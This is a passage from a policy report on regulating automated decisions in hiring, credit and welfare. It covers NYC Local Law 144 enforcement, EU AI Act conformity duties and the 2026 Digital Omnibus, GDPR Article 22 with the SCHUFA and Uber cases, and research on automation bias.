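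The DCWP had found one problem among those companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones, according to DLA Piper, though nobody has established that each one broke the law. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, explain that the possible problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results.

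All 32 companies in the check came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the sample left out any employer that used a tool and published nothing. The DCWP was inspecting employers that had made some effort to comply, and it missed most of the possible problems even there.

The DCWP was supposed to catch such employers through complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached it. One caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The agency received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Its staff had also neglected their own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

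The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller identified.

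The first part of the reply is weak, because an agency that loses most complaints and inspects only companies with published audits would see little non-compliance however common it was. The point about resources is stronger. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to find 44 reports, because there was no public register and employers had put the reports in many different places.

### Why violations are hard to see

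Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they can change whether it applies without changing the software. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total score, with 40% from a software rating, 30% from a written test and 30% from an interview. The software rating has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, provided the employer does not use the rating to overrule the other results. The rating could still determine which of two similar candidates gets the job.

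People saw this difficulty before the rules took effect. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter asked how the rules would treat a score based 90% on interviews and 10% on machine learning. The agency went through two drafts and two public hearings, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), but kept the test of which criterion weighs most. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered".

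Some employers seem unsure whether the law covers them. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on software, which does not exempt them if the software still counts more than any other factor.

Applicants can do little to correct any of this. The DCWP asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool and a description of any notice they received. Someone whose employer broke the law by giving no notice will usually not know that a tool was used, let alone its name. The law also gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit.

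Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the DCWP rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, at least for public documents, since the DCWP had checked the 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each one.

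### What the city changed in 2026

The DCWP became more ambitious in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and reports that the agency has gained a larger budget, more staff and a division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Around the time of a City Council hearing on AI in October, Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

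The duties under Local Law 144 have stayed the same. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed no amended rule. That month, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to assume that this made them safe. A bigger agency could follow up the 17 possible violations that the Comptroller identified, but it would still have trouble finding employers that have decided the law does not cover them.

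### Repair the law or look for something else?

The argument for amending the law is that most of these failures come from specific choices in how it was drafted. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and would have the agency publish all audits in one place. With both changes, an employer that used a scoring tool but was not in the register would be breaking the law, and an inspector could establish this by asking what software it used.

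An amended law would also have to deal with the incentive to hide bad results. One option is to require a minimum impact ratio, so that employers could no longer comply by publishing a very low one. Another is a safe harbour, which would protect employers from some legal claims if they publish their results. A broad safe harbour would serve applicants poorly, because they would learn about discrimination but lose the means to act on it. A narrower one could reduce penalties for employers that publish a bad result and promptly fix the cause, while still allowing applicants to sue.

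The case against relying on repair is that the impact ratio measures too little, even when an auditor calculates it honestly from complete data. Software that picked applicants at random would produce ratios close to 1 for every large group while rejecting most of the best candidates. And a low ratio does not prove unfairness, since it may reflect differences in applicants' experience, as in Weerts's hiring example. The required audit also covers only sex and race, so a tool that screened out older or disabled applicants could still get excellent results.

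Auditing each tool separately can also hide their combined effect. If an employer uses three tools in succession and women have an impact ratio of 0.85 at each stage, every tool meets the four-fifths threshold. Over the whole process, the ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

Applicants would also need a comparison of the algorithm with human recruiters, like the one Amsterdam made with its caseworkers, but no law makes employers publish figures on their human recruiters. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers report on the human process too.

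Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notice to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, as Cunningham and Witt explain. Employers there still have a reason to test for bias, because courts may consider that testing when someone claims discrimination. But New York's experience gives little reason to expect much from notices, which were even rarer than audits in the Cornell study.

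Amending the law still seems worthwhile, because a register and a wider definition would give the city information it now lacks, at modest cost to employers that already commission audits. The ratio would then work best as a warning. An employer whose tool has a low ratio should have to explain the gap or stop using the tool, but a high ratio should not count as proof of fairness. Wright and colleagues found one sign that even the present law can change behaviour, since one company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Whether this left its applicants better off depends on how its recruiters chose among them instead, which the company did not have to measure.

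## What does the EU AI Act require before a system is used?

The EU AI Act requires a supplier to check its data, tests, records and instructions before the first sale. The supplier can usually do this itself, whereas New York requires an outsider to check one ratio. The EU duties will not apply to hiring or credit software until 2 December 2027.

The loan example shows how the Act divides the work between the software firm, as provider, and the bank, as deployer.

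### Is the loan model high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing, and essential services and benefits. The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants or decides who is eligible for public benefits.

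Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. Having a loan officer sign every refusal would not change the classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). On the Commission's reading, a bank could not avoid the AI Act by giving the software's score less weight, although an employer in New York can avoid Local Law 144 that way.

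The draft also counts a score as credit scoring if it is used for an ordinary loan, a mortgage or a phone contract, but not if it is used only for travel loans or premium credit cards. Software that sets the interest rate is not covered unless it also assesses creditworthiness. Fraud detection is not covered either, even if the lender uses the result in its credit assessment. A false fraud alert could therefore lead the lender to refuse the applicant a loan, as a score of 27% did, but the supplier of the fraud detector would have none of the duties described below.

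Some systems on the list can still avoid the high-risk category. The rule, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
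- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances, health or behaviour. The loan model predicts default from a person's payment history, so it is always high-risk.

The exemption matters more for the tools around the model. Suppose the firm also sells the bank a tool that sorts uploaded documents into folders for payslips, bank statements and identity papers. That is probably a narrow procedural task. If the tool also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would lose the exemption, judging by a similar example about visa files in the European Commission's draft. A language model that summarised the bank statements and remarked that the applicant's income looked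 unstable would be evaluating her, so it would be high-risk. The firm could not avoid this by splitting one system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influenced the decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons before release, give them to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. A 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so a rejected applicant will be able to see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it is met.

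### What the supplier must do before the sale

The firm must first set up a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the loan model, one such risk is that people who recently moved to the country get poor scores only because their credit histories are short.

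The firm must test the model against measures and thresholds it set in advance. This rule would have helped Amsterdam, which ran its pilot and then had to argue about whether a 22% difference mattered. However, the Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is tolerable.

The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm has to record where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. It also has to look for gaps and possible bias. In Amsterdam, these duties would have meant asking what the label "investigation-worthy" recorded. In the loan case, the firm should notice that its records cover only people whom earlier lenders accepted.

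A technical file must describe the system's design, data, tests and known limitations, and the firm must keep it for ten years. The system must also log events automatically. With good logs, an inspector could find out which version of the model scored the applicant and perhaps which payment record it used.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum. The firm must state its accuracy figures in the instructions for the bank, and the choice of figure can make a model look better than it is. If 90% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 90% of the time but can't help the bank identify who will default.

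Finally, the firm must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. (Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts solely automated decisions.)

### Who checks the supplier's work?

Before the sale, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. For a credit model, the firm does this itself, and no outsider has to examine the model first. The firm checks its quality management system against the Act, compares the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the model in the EU database.

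The same procedure covers every area of Annex III except biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may still assess itself if it fully applies the official technical standards. If it does not, or if no such standards exist, it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. For AI in products such as medical devices, the product's own safety law determines whether a notified body takes part.

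| System | Who assesses conformity | Must the deployer assess the effect on fundamental rights? | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring at a bank | Provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| CV screening at a private company | Provider | Usually not | 2 December 2027 |
| Welfare screening by a city | Provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | Provider or notified body, depending on standards | Only public bodies and private providers of public services | 2 December 2027 |
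| AI in a medical device | Usually a notified body | No | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas without a new act of parliament. Until it does, a company screening job applicants in Paris will not need an independent check of its software, while one in New York needs an annual bias audit. The Paris company's supplier will have to examine far more than the New York auditor does, but it will not have to show outsiders the results unless an authority asks.

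### Technical standards

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate level of accuracy" are too vague for an engineer to test. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into procedures. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a published standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

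Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show that its own method meets the requirements. A standard could therefore settle in practice questions that the Act leaves open, such as how a provider should examine its data for bias. But if a standard only required the provider to choose a fairness measure and record the choice, following it would give the provider legal protection without limiting which measure it could choose.

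In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these documents by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025, and EU legislators still described the standards as delayed in July 2026. Certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. If the delay continues, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

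### What the bank must do

The bank must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the model's performance, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the model if it finds a serious risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions.

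The bank can become a provider if it sells the model under its own name or substantially modifies it. It would then have all the duties described for the software firm, even though it did not build the model. Since 2026 the Act has specified what the software firm must then give the bank, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the model fails, and access for testing. The firm can avoid this duty in some cases by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

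Before first using the model, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the model, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

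The assessment is useful because the bank set the cut-off and could work out how many recent migrants the cut-off would exclude. But the Act does not require the bank to consult migrants, and it does not specify how much harm should stop the bank from going ahead. The bank sends the results to the supervising authority and need not publish them, but a public body has to put a summary in the EU database.

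Most private employers do not have to assess their software's effect on fundamental rights, although it can deprive someone of a livelihood. They must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty does not cover outside applicants. Data protection law may still require an employer to assess the risks of processing applicants' data.

### After the model goes live

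The firm must collect and analyse information about how the model performs in use, some of it from the bank. This analysis could reveal a change like the reversal of the bias in Amsterdam's pilot.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. An incident is serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. This definition comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

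Unlawful discrimination by the loan model would qualify. The applicant's refusal is a less clear case. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and data protection is a fundamental right, but the mistake was in her payment record, and the model processed that record as designed. A single wrong refusal is also easy to overlook. The firm would probably learn of a pattern only if the bank recorded complaints and passed them on.

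### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were that the standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

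The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that the date of the first sale counts for every later copy of the same type and model. If the firm sells its first copy in November 2027, another bank could buy an identical one in 2032, and neither the firm nor the banks would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The second bank would not need to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private lenders and employers have no final deadline.

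This rewards firms that leave an old model alone, because a lender that improves its model could come under the Act while a competitor that keeps a worse one stays outside it. Credit models usually need refitting as the economy and the borrowers change, and it is unclear when refitting counts as a significant change in design. For banks, the European Commission's draft refers to existing rules on material changes to the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

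Another change should make testing easier. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters, but the Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but only where the use is strictly necessary and no other data would suffice. The permission already applies, but it would not have helped with the Dutch student-finance agency's risk profile, which was probably not AI in the legal sense.

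The safeguards also forbid giving other parties access to the sensitive data. This appears to prevent the bank from sharing the data with an independent auditor, so it would have to run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for outsiders.

The other changes mostly reduce paperwork. Small firms, and companies that have recently outgrown that category, may use a simplified technical file. In a fundamental rights impact assessment, a deployer may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The duty to make sure that staff understand AI has become a duty to support their learning. By 2 September 2027, the Commission will publish guidance with a template for monitoring after release, instead of the binding rules that the original Act called for.

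Some of the Act already applies to hiring and credit systems. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including using software to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026 a recruitment chatbot has had to make clear that it is not a person, unless that is obvious. The GDPR and the laws against discrimination apply as before. But a bank that buys a credit model today does not need a conformity assessment, a registration or a fundamental rights impact assessment for it under the Act. The articles on registration and incident reports were not postponed, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

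### Is self-assessment good enough?

The Act borrows its method from product safety law, and many legal scholars think this method is poorly suited to protecting rights. A laboratory can test whether a toaster will overheat in any kitchen, but whether a loan model discriminates depends on who applies to the bank, where the bank sets the cut-off and whether it can justify the result. The model's provider has to declare conformity before it knows any of this. It also has to decide which remaining risks are acceptable, although the bank's applicants bear them. A toaster that fails once in a million uses may be safe enough, but an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination does not depend on how rarely it happens to others.

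Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung argue that the Act gives providers critical regulatory tasks without adequate oversight or redress. The loan applicant takes no part in the risk management, the conformity assessment or, in practice, the writing of the standards. She can complain to an authority, but she cannot read the technical file, so she would have to suspect a fault without seeing the evidence.

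Defenders reply that outside assessment of every listed system would be slow and expensive, and that there are too few qualified assessors. The legislators make a version of this argument in the Act's preamble, where they explain that they limited certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience lies in product safety. The British government similarly decided that it was too early to certify AI auditors in its own market. Outside assessment might not be very independent either, since a provider would normally choose and pay the notified body, much as online platforms choose and pay their auditors.

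Cost is a weaker argument against verification than it seems. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. That is at most 4.4% of the price, and a supplier could spread it over many customers. The estimate may well be too low, but it would have to be far too low for verification of widely sold hiring or credit software to be unaffordable.

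The shortage of standards and assessors is a better argument, because an assessor without an agreed test would have to invent one, as some of the platforms' auditors did. This justifies a delay but not an indefinite exemption for old private systems, since the standards will be just as useful for checking a model from 2027 as one from 2028.

Defenders of self-assessment also point to market surveillance, in which national authorities check systems already on sale. An authority can demand the technical file and the training data, and in some circumstances the source code. Self-assessment makes these inspections more productive because the provider must record its tests and known weaknesses in advance, and a false record can be used against it. This is a real improvement on New York, where an inspector may find no such records. But the records protect applicants only if authorities inspect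 them, and a provider that expects no inspection has little reason to record unfavourable findings.

As a reasonable compromise, the Commission could use its existing power to require outside assessment of the most widely used hiring, credit and benefits systems once the standards are ready. Smaller providers could continue to assess themselves, while authorities check a random sample of their files. Not every supplier would then have to hire an assessor, but any firm's declaration might be compared with its model.

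## Does putting a person in the decision protect those affected?

The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet, but Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018, in the hope that a person will notice the software's errors. European regulators and courts have begun to act against companies that leave people out of serious decisions. However, most of the experimental evidence on whether people catch the errors once they are involved is discouraging.

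### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that this right is in principle a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody has objected.

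There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to data on health, ethnicity and other sensitive matters.

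Suppose the bank's software applies the cut-off without a loan officer looking at the applications. The bank would probably argue that automating the decision is necessary for entering into loan contracts. If the argument succeeds, the applicant can still demand that a person reconsider her case, and can show a receipt for the payment she supposedly missed.

If an officer took a real part in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant cannot use it to demand a review. She keeps her other GDPR rights, such as the right to have inaccurate data corrected. But the rule gives the bank a reason to add an officer who does very little, because if that officer's involvement passes for genuine, the bank avoids both the prohibition and the safeguards.

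### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

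That defence would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic, because it did not make the decision. The lender might have had to, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The CJEU closed the gap by giving "decision" a broad meaning. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. SCHUFA's scoring therefore had to fall within one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

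The judges set no figure for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores almost certainly meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 does. The test is still harder to evade than New York's, which depends on the weight an employer officially gives the software, because a court following the SCHUFA reasoning would look at what happened to the people with low scores.

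The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used. In the loan example, the bank runs the model itself, so the legal outcome would depend on whether its officers do more than confirm the score.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber used software to monitor how its drivers drove and how customers rated them. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare or trips the driver accepted without meaning to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, a permanent one, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

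The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought a collective complaint to the French regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition on solely automated decisions and not telling drivers enough about them. The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) attributes the first finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (reprinted in Ravia and Hammer, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully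 Automated Deactivation*, 2026).

The authority did not object to Uber rating its drivers or removing some of them, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The article puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover. The GDPR allows up to 4%, which would have been about €1.78 billion. Uber's fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine.

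Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's present system includes human review and a chance to appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. By 8 October Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final decision.

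The figure of 126 bears more on the size of the fine than on whether Uber broke the law, because Article 22 protects each driver individually. It also covers only one year and omits drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total. The point about brief suspensions is harder to answer, because Article 22 applies only to significant effects. Losing an hour's work may not be significant, but losing a week's work just before the rent is due probably is. Whether permanent deactivations were automatic is a factual question that Uber's internal records should settle.

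The drivers waited about six years for this result, and a fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

According to the Dutch authority, nobody looked at these deactivations, which makes the case relatively easy. An earlier case was harder because Uber argued that its staff had checked the software's decisions, and the lower court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers, who had challenged Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs, over decisions that included dismissals. The appeal judges found that Uber's checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, and treated the decisions as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)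 reports that the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information about the algorithms as a trade secret.

### What the UK changed

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. On 5 February 2026 it replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions.

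| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Permitted grounds | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Most ordinary grounds for using personal data |
| If the decision uses sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest |
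| What the person can do | Obtain human intervention, give a view, contest the decision | The same, plus a right to information about the decision |

For a loan applicant the change may make little difference, since an EU bank can often rely on the contract exception. It matters more to people whose case fits none of the exceptions. In the EU, an organisation that wants to decide automatically about such a person has to put someone in charge of the decision beforehand. In the UK, the person usually has to ask for a human afterwards, which takes time and confidence that many people lack. (A law in Colorado also provides for human review of some decisions.)

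Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can define that phrase further by regulation, with parliament's approval, so a future government could narrow or widen the protection without a new act.

In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, set out a draft test for whether a person's involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, take account of the data behind it, and be both able and authorised to change the outcome. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The test applies to each decision separately, so if a manager checks one file in twenty, the other nineteen decisions are solely automated. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count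 as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The draft sets demanding standards for reviewers, but its definition of a decision excludes some software. The regulator proposes that a system is not making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits office might say the same about a savings limit, or even about dividing annual income by 26. But Robodebt used that calculation to evaluate each claimant's past income, which would be a good reason to call the result a decision. The final guidance should say explicitly that such results are decisions.

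EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised the draft for covering an "extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, as the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In mid-November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, and a statutory code is also to come.

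Many British employers would probably fail the draft test. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but in practice the tools were making them without meaningful human involvement, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). These employers had volunteered, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

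This finding casts doubt on organisations' reports about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a figure that 1% of British businesses used solely automated decisions in 2024, and infers that such decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study would presumably have given the same answers.

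### The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes would turn Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. They would also let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The second change concerns the word "necessary". If loan officers could read the applications, a strict regulator may conclude that automatic refusals are convenient for the bank but not necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could refuse people automatically anyway, but would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

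Several member states objected to the rewriting. In April 2026 the Council's presidency, which leads negotiations among the governments, circulated a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise retains the looser reading of "necessary", but puts it in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but cannot override the article. The text was still under negotiation and also needed the European Parliament's agreement. If the recital survives, EU lenders will be able to automate refusals nearly as freely as UK lenders.

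### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of the students a computer that usually prompted them correctly. On test events for which the computer gave no prompt, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer prompted students to do something wrong, they did it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the prompt.

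Experts also follow wrong suggestions. In a study in the journal *Radiology* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists never classified the images without suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases, but it seems too large for that to explain it fully. They could also see the whole image and had full authority to disagree, which is more than many caseworkers have.

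In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The 90% is an upper figure, because some of the simulated bias was more extreme than in real systems. The participants also had no real vacancy to fill.

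The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the software. Using the fair system instead reduced gender bias, which suggests that an employer would do better to fix the model than to rely on recruiters to correct it.

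Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal was fresh in their minds. On this evidence, the problem is partly that people defer to advice in general, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve it.

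Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to compare with the score.

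Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the software. A reviewer who has only the information the model used, and weighs it less well, will mostly delay the decision rather than improve it.

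### Ben Green's critique

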